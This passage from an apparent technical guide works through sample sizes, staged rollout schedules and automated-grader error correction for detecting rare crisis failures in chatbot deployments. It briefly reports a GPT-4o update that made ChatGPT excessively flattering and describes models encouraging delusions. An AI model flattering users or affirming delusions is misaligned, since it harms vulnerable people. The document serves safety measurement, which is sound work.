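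The last row concerns a developer who tracks ten kinds of failure, such as giving information about methods of suicide, encouraging a delusion, or omitting a helpline. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a 0.5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm then stays within 5% even if the categories overlap, because it cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate chances. The stricter threshold raises *z*₁₋α from 1.645 to 2.576, which multiplies the required sample by 1.89.

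That factor is modest only because it assumes that every category has a baseline of 0.03%. If the ten categories instead share the 0.03% equally, each has a baseline of 0.003%, and the test needs about 3.9 million users per arm. **Splitting the failures costs far more than correcting for the number of tests.**

The developer could avoid the split by testing all failures together, but this works poorly if only one category gets worse. A 50% rise in one of ten equal categories raises the total by just 5%, and detecting that would take 17 million users per arm. Testing the categories separately still takes many users, but it would detect this rise with less than a quarter as many.

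Whether the developer needs the correction depends on how the test results determine the release decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules that Spotify uses. If any one result can trigger a decision, every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the developer must correct the false-alarm rate. If a change ships only when every test passes, an extra test cannot make a bad release more likely, but it can block a good one, so the developer must correct the power instead. Suppose a developer requires ten independent non-inferiority tests, each of which passes a new model only if the data rule out a rise larger than a stated margin. At 80% power each, a model that is no worse in any category would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising each test to 98% power guarantees at least 80%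 power overall, but requires about 2.2 times the sample that a single test needs at 80% power.

Halting a rollout when any category shows a rise is the first kind of decision. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, says that a decision to abort an experiment needs a correction across all the metrics. He defends Bonferroni against more powerful alternatives partly because it fits into a sample-size formula with a single substitution. Calculating a sample size for the Benjamini–Hochberg method requires a guess about how many of the categories have really changed. Holm's method, another alternative, would not help here because it relaxes the threshold only after the first significant result, which is already enough to halt the rollout.

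Not everyone thinks corrections are worth much. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, points out that they guard against a world in which every apparent effect is false, whereas a real set of results is usually a mixture. A stricter threshold can remove the true findings and leave a false one standing. He suggests looking at the whole pattern of results as well. If failures were more common in the test arm in nine or ten of the ten categories, that would be worrying even if no single category passed its threshold, since identical models would do this only about 1% of the time. (The 1% assumes independent categories, and a user who meets two kinds of failure breaks that assumption.)

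### Teenagers, languages and other small groups

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 5% of the invented service's users are teenagers, with the same baseline failure rate as everyone else. An arm of 206,000 users then contains 10,300 teenagers, who would encounter about three failures a week between them with the old model. Their failure rate would have to more than quadruple before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 50% rise among teenagers would take 206,000 teenagers in each arm, or 4.1 million users per arm in total.

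For speakers of a language used by 1% of users, the expected number of failures in the control arm is 0.6. Even if the new model failed these speakers five times as often, the two arms together would usually have fewer than five failures, which is too few for the exact test to detect a difference.

Pandey and colleagues describe the same difficulty with individual machines at Azure. A machine running ten virtual machines for ten days is expected to have about 0.03 interruptions. About 97% of the time it has none, so its measured rate is zero. In most other cases it has one, and its measured rate is more than 30 times the average. Ranking machines by these rates would be useless, so the engineers test each machine against the whole fleet and rank by the strength of the evidence. A chatbot developer could not safely compare teenagers with all users in the same way, because teenagers may be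 in crisis more often than adults whichever model they use. The fair comparison is with teenagers in the control arm, but failures in that group are just as scarce.

Small groups are still worth testing because a large rise confined to one group can be easier to detect there than in the overall rate. If the new model failed teenagers five times as often as the old one and everyone else at the old rate, the overall rate would rise by 20%, and detecting that rise would take 1.13 million users per arm. A test on teenagers alone would need about 7,700 teenagers per arm, which means enrolling about 155,000 users per arm, and somewhat more with the exact method. The developer should choose a few such groups before the rollout and include them in the Bonferroni count, because searching dozens of groups afterwards will nearly always turn up an apparent rise by chance.

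The more common mistake is to treat the absence of a detected increase in harm in a small group as evidence of safety. Schmidt gives the example of a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, which reported "no increase in intracranial or fatal bleeding" in one subgroup of patients. The estimated ratio of bleeding risks was 0.86, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the data were compatible with an 87% increase in bleeding.

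### Choosing the rise worth detecting

The calculations so far have taken the size of the rise as an input. A team may be tempted to choose that size last, once it knows how many users it can spare. With 10,000 users per arm, it could make its test look adequate by declaring that only a fivefold rise matters. Medical trials have had the same problem. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for such trials, recommends choosing a difference that at least one stakeholder group considers realistic or important.

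*New guidance to improve sample size calculations for trials* lists seven methods that researchers use, including seeking opinions, reviewing earlier evidence, running pilot studies and applying health economics. Another is the standardized effect size, which divides the difference by the spread between individuals. It would be a poor choice for crisis failures because an increase from 0.03% to 0.06% would double the number of people harmed but equal only 0.017 standard deviations, less than a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

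Starting from that number of people makes more sense. Suppose the developer, after consulting clinicians, decides that a rollout must detect a change that adds 1,000 affected users a week. With 10 million users, the baseline is 3,000 affected users a week, so the increase is 33% and the test needs 433,000 users per arm. With a billion users, an additional 1,000 is an increase of only 0.33%, and the test would need 3.7 billion users per arm.

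For small rises, the general relation is

*n* ≈ 12.4 *p*₀*U*² / *E*²,

where *U* is the number of weekly users and *E* is the number of additional affected users that the developer wants to be able to detect. Because *U* is squared, a service that grows tenfold needs a hundred times as many people in its test to hold itself to the same number of victims. A very large service can detect smaller percentage changes than a small one, but it cannot detect a change that harms a thousand more people each week, at least not by this method.

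The error rates should also depend on the consequences of each error. Kaur sets the required strength of evidence by comparing the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. The usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power allow a missed-rise rate four times the false-alarm rate, which is hard to defend if a false alarm delays the release by a few days and a missed rise means more failures in conversations about suicide. Swapping the two error rates in the sample-size formula doesn't change the number of users needed, so the 206,000 users per arm that give a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would also give a 20% false-alarm rate and 95% power. A developer who can tolerate pausing one harmless release in five can therefore cut the proportion of missed rises from 20% to 5% without adding users.

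### Power calculated from the result

After a test finds no significant rise, someone may check whether it had enough power by putting the observed rise into the power formula. Suppose the control arm has 62 failures and the test arm has 75. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(62 + 75) = 11.7, so the observed difference of 13 is 1.11 standard deviations, which is not significant. If the true rise were equal to the observed 21%, the power would be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 1.11, which is about 30%.

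Observed power adds no information here, because it is calculated entirely from the test statistic of 1.11 that already determined the significance. A result exactly on the significance threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and a non-significant result always has less, so every failed test can be said to have had low observed power. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) called this use of observed power "fundamentally flawed", but it is still common.

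Observed power can also mislead. Schmidt compares two results that both have an observed power of 7%, a risk ratio of 0.86 with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.91 and a risk ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first interval includes almost a doubling of the risk, while the second excludes any increase above about 1%. A confidence interval is equally informative for the rollout. With 75 failures against 62, the rate ratio is 1.21 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.69, so the new model's failure rate could be anywhere from about 14% lower to 69% higher than the old model's.

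Some power calculations made after the data arrive avoid this objection. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that post-hoc power is not automatically invalid. It is useful, for example, when the baseline turns out to be 0.02% instead of 0.03%. The developer can then recalculate the power to detect the 50% rise chosen before the test, and will find that it was about 65%, not 80%. This figure depends on the number of users and the baseline but not on the observed difference between the arms, so it does describe how sensitive the test was. Power that low is also a good reason to collect more failures before deciding.

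## Setting the rollout fraction and the observation window

The sample sizes so far assume arms of equal size, but a rollout that starts with 1% of users leaves the other 99% on the old model. Let *f* be the rollout fraction, the share of users on the new model, and let *n* now be the number of users in the test arm alone. The control arm has *n*(1 − *f*)/*f* users, and the variance of the difference between the two failure rates is

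(*p*₀/*n*) × (*R* + *f*/(1 − *f*)).

Repeating the earlier derivation with this variance gives the size of the test arm:

*n* = 6.18 (*R* + *f*/(1 − *f*)) / (*p*₀(*R* − 1)²).

When *f* is one half, *f*/(1 − *f*) equals 1 and the formula is the same as before. The *R* in the brackets comes from chance variation in the test arm and *f*/(1 − *f*) comes from chance variation in the control arm, so enlarging the control arm shrinks only *f*/(1 − *f*). To detect a 50% rise, the test arm needs 206,000 users if half of all users have the new model, 144,000 if a fifth do, 133,000 if a tenth do, and 124,000 if 1% do. With an infinitely large control arm, it would still need just under 124,000.

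Zhou and colleagues find that enlarging the control arm shortens an experiment, but by less and less. If both arms have equal variance, a control arm twice the size of the test arm saves 25% of the time, one four times the size saves 37.5%, and one nine times the size saves 44.4%. The nine-to-one split needs 178% more users in total than equal arms would. They advise against putting less than 20% of users in the test arm because the additional time saved is so small. The reason to start a rollout at 1% is therefore to limit harm rather than to make the test more efficient.

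If grading conversations is expensive, the developer can save money by grading only a sample of the control arm, since the additional control users add little power. At a 1% rollout on a service with 10 million users, the developer could grade conversations from all 100,000 users in the test arm and a random 900,000 of the 9.9 million in the control arm. The smallest detectable rise in the harm rate would go from about 52% to about 54%.

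If the total number of users is fixed instead, an equal split is close to the best choice. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?*, a 2025 study of trial design, finds that unequal arms help most when the two success probabilities differ and are far from one half. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) simulated a cautious policy against a much more variable one, and giving the variable policy 81% of the traffic cut the variance by about 18%. The gain is much smaller for two chatbot models with similar failure rates. If the new model's failure rate is 50% higher, the best split gives it about 55% of users, and the variance is only 1% lower than with an equal split.

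### What a 1% rollout can detect

The table shows the smallest rise in the harm rate that a one-week test with 1% of users on the new model would detect with 80% power. All the figures are calculated from the invented service's baseline of 0.03%.

| Weekly users | Users on the new model | Failures expected at the old rate | Rate ratio by the formula | Rate ratio by the exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
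| 1 million | 10,000 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 30 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 300 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 3,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

A service with a million users could reliably detect only a tripling of its failure rate, and would miss a doubling about 60% of the time. A service with a billion users could detect a 5% rise in its failure rate.

The formula is too pessimistic in the first row because it sets the false-alarm threshold using the variance that would apply if failures had become more common. This makes little difference when the arms are the same size, but it matters a lot when the test arm is tiny and three failures are expected in it.

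Tests that estimate the variance from the data have a similar fault. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses Welch's *t*-test, the standard comparison of two averages, on heavily skewed data such as the number of videos each user uploads. The skew in the two arms cancels if the arms are the same size and the models are identical, but if the test arm is smaller, some skew remains and the test detects a rise less often than it should. Crisis failures are extremely skewed because nearly every user has none. With a million users and a 1% rollout, the nominal 5% false-alarm rate would actually be about 1%, and the test would miss more real rises. The paper's formula implies that the service would need roughly 39 million users before the false-alarm rate came within one percentage point of 5%. Below that size, the exact binomial test is a better choice because its false-alarm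 rate never exceeds 5%.

The table assumes that the developer grades every conversation and that the grader never makes a mistake. In real tests, developers grade only a fraction of conversations, and graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. A developer who grades conversations from a tenth of the users in each arm gets the precision of a service one row higher in the table, as does one whose true baseline failure rate is 0.003%. Splitting the failures into categories reduces each count further.

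OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-5.1 suggest how far a real test can fall short of its theoretical power. With 800 million weekly users, a perfectly graded 1% test would detect a relative rise of about 5% if the baseline rate were 0.03%. But when OpenAI reported on its tests in November 2025, it warned of wide error bars, which it attributed to the extremely low prevalence of undesired responses and the relatively small size of the tests. It did not publish the number of users or the failure rate, so readers cannot tell which factor contributed more.

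### How many people the test itself harms

A small rollout fraction exposes fewer people each day, but the test takes longer. The number of extra failures that a worse model causes before the test has enough data is the size of the test arm multiplied by *p*₀(*R* − 1), which comes to

6.18 (*R* + *f*/(1 − *f*)) / (*R* − 1).

Neither the baseline nor the size of the service appears in this expression. For a 50% rise on a service with 10 million weekly users, it gives (arithmetic):

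| Rollout fraction | Users needed in the test arm | Time to reach that number | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124,000 | 9 days | 19 |
| 5% | 128,000 | 2 days | 19 |
| 25% | 151,000 | 10 hours | 23 |
| 50% | 206,000 | 7 hours | 31 |

Raising the rollout fraction from 1% to 5% makes the test about five times faster and hardly changes the number of extra failures before detection. That number depends more on the size of the rise in the failure rate. At a 1% rollout, about 12 extra failures occur before the test detects a doubling, compared with about 37 for a 20% rise and 69 for a 10% rise. A slightly worse model harms more people before detection than a much worse one because detecting a small rise takes many more users.

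Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, warn that a small test can cost more than a large one. SQR, short for speed, quality and risk, is LinkedIn's method for deciding when to expand an experiment. In their example, a change reduces revenue by 1%. A two-week test on 10% of users would not detect the loss, but a two-day test on 50% would. The two-week test would also lose more money, because it is equivalent to 1.4 days of full exposure (0.10 × 14), compared with 1.0 day for the two-day test (0.50 × 2).

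The calculation assumes, however, that the developer stops as soon as it has enough data. If every stage lasts at least a week, a larger fraction causes more harm. In one week, a 50% rise in the failure rate would add 15 failures at a 1% rollout, 75 at 5% and 375 at 25%. The difference matters most when the new model is much worse. A model that failed five times as often would add 120 failures at 1% and 3,000 at 25%.

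Withdrawing a model also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the full rollback of a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering took around 24 hours. On the hypothetical service with 10 million users, a 50% rise in the failure rate adds about 210 failures a day when everyone has the new model, but about two a day when 1% of users have it.

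A developer could use these figures to set a limit on harm. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes fixing a budget for the cumulative harm of a rollout. Its algorithm makes each stage as large as possible while keeping the probability of exceeding the budget below a chosen level. If that level is 5% for a rollout with three stages, each stage could have about a 1.7% chance of exceeding the budget.

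A cruder version is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the developer will accept 50 extra failures in the first stage, even if the new model fails three times as often. Each user-week adds 0.0006 expected extra failures, so the stage can include about 83,000 users for a week. If the first stage rules out any rise above 50%, the next stage could include about 333,000 users for a week under the same limit. The main version of Li and colleagues' algorithm assumes normally distributed outcomes, which poorly describes a stage with three or four failures.

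### A schedule for 10 million users

Suppose a service with 10 million weekly users plans to give the new model to 1%, 5%, 25% and then 100% of them, spending a week at each of the first three stages. If the developer tests each week's data separately, the chances of detecting a rise are as follows (arithmetic).

| Stage | Failures expected at the old rate | 50% rise | 20% rise | 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
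| 1% | 30 | 78% | 26% | 12% |
| 5% | 150 | over 99% | 73% | 31% |
| 25% | 750 | over 99% | over 99% | 75% |
| 100% | 3,000 | no control arm | no control arm | no control arm |

The 1% stage would almost certainly detect a tripling of the failure rate, but it would miss a 20% rise three times out of four. The 5% stage reliably detects rises of about 22% or more, and the 25% stage rises of about 11% or more. If neither of the first two stages detected a 20% rise, it would have caused 6 + 30 + 150 = 186 extra failures by the end of the third week.

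At 100%, the developer loses the control arm and can only compare failures before and after the release. The 25% stage is therefore the last good opportunity to detect a rise. A week at 50% would give the most power, but it would lower the smallest detectable rise only from 11% to 9% and give the new model to twice as many people.

A 5% rise would pass all three stages slightly more than half the time and would then add 150 failures every week. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a strong concern at Netflix that small regressions accumulate. Five successive releases that each raised the failure rate by 5% would leave it 28% higher, even though the developer had tested every release.

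Running three tests also creates three chances for a false alarm when the models are identical, so the overall false-alarm rate could reach 14% unless the developer uses a sequential test.

The rollout advances on a fixed timetable. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) calls this a time-based ramp-up and describes two alternatives, one based on statistical power and one on risk. Li and colleagues note that Apple's App Store, for example, releases updates on a fixed seven-day schedule. The 2019 paper recommends the time-based kind as a practical way for companies to start. But for rare failures, the timetable has to follow from the power calculation, because a one-day stage at 1% of the invented service would produce only four or five failures.

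A rollout rule designed for ordinary metrics, such as LinkedIn's, may not suit crisis failures. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, LinkedIn's algorithm assumes there is no effect and recommends expanding the test. Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of wrongly judging a risky change safe in the early stages, partly because LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly by other means. This seems to work well for ordinary metrics. In a replay of 484 past experiments, the algorithm recommended expanding 58% of them after one day at a 5% rollout, and it would have recommended the same for all of those after seven days. But at a 1% rollout, a week of data on crisis failures is normally inconclusive, so the rule would approve most changes that raise the failure rate by 20%.

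Their definition of risk multiplies the size of an effect by the share of users affected, but it usefully sets a minimum for that share so that a very harmful change still counts when it affects few people. Without this minimum, a failure that can happen only to the 0.15% of users who are in crisis would look almost harmless.

### How long to wait, whatever the sample size

The observation window for a 25% stage on this service needs to be much longer than the ten hours that the sample-size formula gives for detecting a 50% rise in the harm rate, because the people and conversations in those ten hours would not represent normal use.

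A concurrent control arm cancels any change in the number of crises that affects both models equally, such as a weekly cycle. But if the new model is worse only in certain conversations, such as those late at night at the weekend, a test from Monday to Wednesday would miss the difference. Xu and colleagues advise teams to spend at least one full week at the stage with the most statistical power.

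Short tests also over-represent frequent users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors, although daily visitors are half of the population. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the test. A chatbot developer would have this problem if some people used the chatbot only in a crisis. Since the unit here is the user-week, a full week includes these people as often as they appear in that week's normal traffic.

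Users may also react to the novelty of a change, so its early effect may not last. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a Microsoft experiment that replaced the Outlook.com button on the MSN home page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because confused users kept pressing it, and the difference shrank rapidly each day. An effect can also grow as people get used to a feature. A new chatbot personality might attract people who want to see what it will say, which would inflate the failure count in the first days. Or people might take weeks to trust it enough to mention suicide. If an effect is still changing, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend running the experiment until the effect stabilizes.

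After the developer switches a user to the new model, the user may continue a long conversation that began with the old one. The old model's replies are then part of the new model's input, so early results partly reflect the old model's behaviour. OpenAI's offline tests deliberately recreate this situation, typically with very long conversations that already contain undesired behaviour from past models. In a rollout, the developer could report conversations that began after the switch separately, but a two-day window would contain few long ones.

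Memory across conversations can delay a problem further. OpenAI reported that user memory sometimes contributed to worse flattery after the GPT-4o update, although it had no evidence of a general increase. A model that stores a user's delusion as a fact might do little harm on the first day but much more after a month of agreeing with it. Emotional reliance could take just as long to develop, and adding users to the rollout would not reveal it within a week.

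Developers can look for such effects in a staged rollout if they keep earlier users on the new model and choose each new group at random. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a design in which one group has the new version from the start and another switches to it later. Comparing the two groups in the same week isolates the effect of longer exposure. In the third week of the schedule above, 500,000 users have had the new model for at least a week, and 2 million have just received it. If longer exposure raised the failure rate by about 24%, this comparison would have a calculated 80% power to detect the increase. The comparison covers at most two weeks of earlier exposure, so detecting slower effects would require a control group that stays on the old model after launch.

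### Volunteers, early adopters and people who switch models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches. Volunteers can give detailed feedback, and randomly assigning them to the old or new model allows a fair comparison among them, but the result may not apply to other users. If most volunteers are enthusiastic adults who use the chatbot for work, a model that has gotten worse with lonely teenagers could easily pass.

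Early adopters create the same bias, but it is harder to notice. Suppose the new model works only in the latest version of the app. People who update right away may differ from those who wait in their age, the phones they own and how much they use the chatbot. The developer should randomly assign the old or new model among people who have already updated, and compare only those two groups.

Random assignment is also less effective if users can choose their model. Li and colleagues explicitly assume full compliance, meaning everyone uses the version they were assigned. Suppose instead that switching entirely to the new model would raise failures by 50%, but 20% of the test arm's use is still with the old model. The observed rise is then 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and at a 1% rollout the test arm needs about 46% more users than under full compliance. If 10% of the control arm's use is also with the new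 model, the observed rate ratio falls to 1.40/1.05 = 1.33, and the test arm needs about 237,000 users instead of the 124,000 needed under full compliance.

Removing the people who switched would bias the result. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to agree with a delusion may go back to the old model because the new one refuses. Removing that person from the test arm, while keeping similar people in the control arm, would make the new model look better than it is. It is safer to count every user in the arm to which the developer assigned them, accept the smaller observed rise, and recruit enough users to detect it.

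Sometimes the service itself switches models. GPT-5.1 Auto is designed to send each query to the most suitable model, and OpenAI mentions routing to specific safer models as a possible response to undesired replies. If both arms sent most crisis conversations to the same third model, a serious fault in the new model would hardly change the failure rate. The measured rate would correctly estimate harm to users under the current routing, but a later routing change could expose users to the fault even if the model stayed the same.

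## Allowing for mistakes by the automated grader

The calculations so far assume that the developer recognizes each crisis failure without error. But 206,000 users who each receive 20 replies get more than four million replies a week, too many for people to read. An automated grader has to assess most of them, and it makes mistakes.

A developer could grade conversations in three steps. A lightweight classifier first screens all traffic for conversations that might involve a crisis. A language model, the grader, then reads those conversations and labels each reply as a failure or not. Finally, clinicians review a sample of the labels. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe similar graders at OpenAI, where a GPT-5 model with a fixed prompt for each type of misbehaviour labels the last reply in a conversation.

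The pipeline's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose the invented service's pipeline has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, both measured per user-week. The 80% could come from a screen that forwards 90% of failures to a grader that flags 89% of them. Improving either sensitivity or specificity usually worsens the other, because a grader that flags more borderline replies catches more failures but also flags more acceptable replies.

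OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (another name for sensitivity). To get useful recall, the company has to tolerate some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Why most flags are false

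In an arm of 206,000 users on the old model, about 62 users encounter a failure in a week, and the pipeline flags 49 of them. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else, which adds 206 users. Of the 255 flags, 49 are correct, so the precision is about 19%.

If *p* is the true failure rate, the share of users flagged is

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

For the old model, *q* is 0.124%. If failures become 50% more common, *q* rises to 0.136%, an increase of only about 10%, because the false flags stay the same. Putting these flagged shares into the sample-size formula in place of the failure rates gives 1.1 million users per arm instead of 206,000. A developer who still used 206,000 per arm would have 28% power instead of 80%.

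Most of this loss comes from the false flags. The table keeps the sensitivity at 80% and changes only the specificity (arithmetic).

| Specificity | Share of flags that are real | Apparent rise when failures rise 50% | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 9 million |
| 99.9% | 19% | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 99.99% | 71% | 35% | 344,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 258,000 |

If the grader misses a fifth of all failures, the required sample rises by only 25%, from 206,000 to 258,000. If it also wrongly flags one user in a thousand, the required sample grows to more than four times that larger figure.

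A specificity of 99.9% per user-week is harder to reach than it may look. If a user receives 20 replies in a week, the pipeline has 20 chances to flag that user wrongly, so it can wrongly flag only about one acceptable reply in 20,000. The screen makes this easier, because if it sends 1% of users to the grader, the grader can wrongly flag about a tenth of the acceptable cases it receives and still meet the target.

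Published tests of graders do not show whether real ones do this well. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a GPT-4o grader's ratings of chatbot conversations about suicide risk with clinicians' ratings, using 1,350 pairs. The grader understated the risk in 4.5% of pairs and overstated it in 3.9%. Errors of that size are tolerable in a test where the grader rated 21.8% of items as having high potential for harm. Among all users of the invented service, overstating the risk 3.9% of the time would produce about 130 false flags for every real failure. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the counsellor replies that experts judged harmful, but all 100 dialogues came from categories of harm, so the test could not measure how often the grader would flag an ordinary conversation.

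Williams and colleagues report that, across four OpenAI releases, the grader labelled between 3.7 and 5.6 production replies per 100,000 as self-harm violations. Even if every flag were false, the grader would have wrongly flagged at most about six acceptable replies per 100,000, but this limit does not rule out that most of the flags were false.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

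If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both arms, it makes a real rise harder to see but does not create a false one. Its error rates may change with the new model, however, because the new model writes differently. Suppose the new model is no worse than the old one, but it often repeats a frightened user's belief before gently questioning it, and the grader sometimes mistakes the repetition for agreement. If this lowers the specificity from 99.9% to 99.888%, the flagged share rises from 0.124% to 0.136%, just as it would if real failures had become 50% more common. **A fall in specificity of 0.012 percentage points, or one extra false flag for every 8,300 users, imitates the whole rise.**

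A fall in the grader's sensitivity can instead hide a rise in the harm rate. The new model's failures might be subtler, for example if it encourages a delusion through a series of sympathetic questions without ever stating agreement. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 53%, a true 50% rise in the harm rate leaves the flagged share unchanged. A fall to 67% would hide half of that rise.

More traffic solves neither problem, because the test compares only flagged shares, and more traffic just makes the estimates of those shares more precise. If the models are identical and specificity falls by the 0.012 points, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would report a rise 18% of the time with 100,000 users per arm, 80% with 1.1 million, and almost always with 10 million. If sensitivity falls to 53%, the test would detect the real rise only about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of users.

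*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of a grader reversing the order of two models. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval far from zero.

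Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model and treating a difference between the two values as a warning. This check would probably reveal a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 53%. It would not reveal the 0.012-percentage-point fall in specificity, which changes the sum by 0.00012. Exam answers are wrong often enough that this change would hardly matter, but it matters a great deal for a failure that affects three users in ten thousand.

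### Having clinicians review the flags

If clinicians review every flag in both arms and the developer counts only the failures they confirm, the false flags are excluded, even if the grader makes more of them with one model than with the other. The confirmed rates are then 0.024% and 0.036%, which restores the 50% difference. The test needs 258,000 users per arm instead of 1.1 million, but requires about 670 clinical reviews in total.

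Reviewing a random half of the flags and doubling the confirmed count is also valid, but the test would then need about 1.8 times as many users. The extra users would produce so many more flags that clinicians would do only about a tenth fewer reviews. A very large service with more users than the test needs could still reasonably review a sample.

Clinicians have to review flags from both arms. If they checked only the control arm and found that 19% of flags were real, the developer might apply that percentage to the test arm too. But if failures had become 50% more common, about 26% of the test arm's flags would be real. Using 19% for both arms would again make the rise look like 10%.

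### Why missed failures are costly to count

Counting confirmed failures does not correct for the 20% of failures that the pipeline misses. In an arm of 258,000 users on the old model, there would be about 15 missed failures among more than 257,000 unflagged users, or one in 16,600. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 unflagged users at random, they would have a 94% chance of finding no failures. Reviewing 10,000 would take more than 800 hours at five minutes per user, and they would still have a 55% chance of finding none.

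If a sample of 10,000 contained no missed failures, the rule of three would still allow a rate of missed failures as high as the entire baseline rate. If it contained one, that case would represent about 26 missed failures in the arm, compared with 62 confirmed ones, so one clinician's judgement on it could change the estimated total by more than a quarter.

Two-phase weighting makes better use of the reviews. In the first phase, the pipeline labels everyone. In the second, clinicians review a random sample in which some kinds of case have a higher chance of selection than others. If case *i* had a probability πᵢ of selection, each failure that the clinicians find counts as 1/πᵢ failures, so the estimated total is

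Σ 1/πᵢ

over the failures found. A failure from a group that clinicians review in full counts once, and one from a group in which they review one case in a hundred counts a hundred times. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the grader is poor, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

Clinicians can use the screen's results to choose which conversations to review. If the screen forwards 1% of users to the grader, the arm has about 2,260 users whom the screen forwarded but the grader did not flag. About one in 290 of them met a failure, so clinicians could review them all and find about eight of the 15 missed failures. The rest are among the 255,000 users whose conversations the screen discarded. Only about one in 33,000 of those users met a failure, so no affordable random sample would reliably find these failures.

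It would take less work to measure sensitivity directly on known failures. Clinicians could collect 100 failures from each model in test conversations about crises, and the developer could count how many the pipeline flags. The difference between the two sensitivities would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 53% would be obvious. If each model fails in 20% of the test conversations, clinicians would need to review about 500 per model. However, real failures may differ from those in tests, for example by developing over weeks of conversation.

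### Correcting the rates with a formula

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction for an imperfect test in 1978. It solves the equation for the flagged share *q* to recover the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the old model, this gives (0.00124 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.0003, the correct baseline. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to language-model graders. The grader's errors are measured on a calibration set of human-labelled cases, and the paper shows that the estimator remains unbiased when failures are much more common in that set than in the traffic. This only works if the grader's error rate on failures is the same in both places, and so is its error rate on acceptable replies.

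When failures are rare, the estimator requires an extremely accurate value for specificity. If clinicians label 10,000 acceptable cases and the pipeline wrongly flags ten of them, the true false-flag rate could be between 0.05% and 0.18%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.095%, three times the baseline. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate for the invented service would have more than five times the variance of an estimate made without the grader, by counting failures in the reviewed cases.

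When both arms have the same error rates, subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels most of this uncertainty and leaves

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction gives the right size for the increase in the failure rate, but it scales up the chance variation by the same factor, so the test still needs 1.1 million users per arm. If the grader's error rates differ between the arms, the developer has to know its specificity in each arm to within a small fraction of 0.012 percentage points, which would take millions of labelled cases.

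The estimator also fails completely when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a grader for customer transaction agents, notes that a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human labels. It also warns that the grader caught about one in five failure patterns, while the formula needs the share of individual failed replies it caught. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by using a per-reply sensitivity in a per-user-week calculation.

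Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct approach. Clinicians label a random sample of users from each arm, and the developer calculates

*p* = (share flagged in all traffic) + (average of clinician's label − grader's label in the sample),

where a failure is 1 and an acceptable case is 0. The second term is the grader's average error, so the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. With yes-or-no labels, they show that no other estimator of this kind can do better in large samples.

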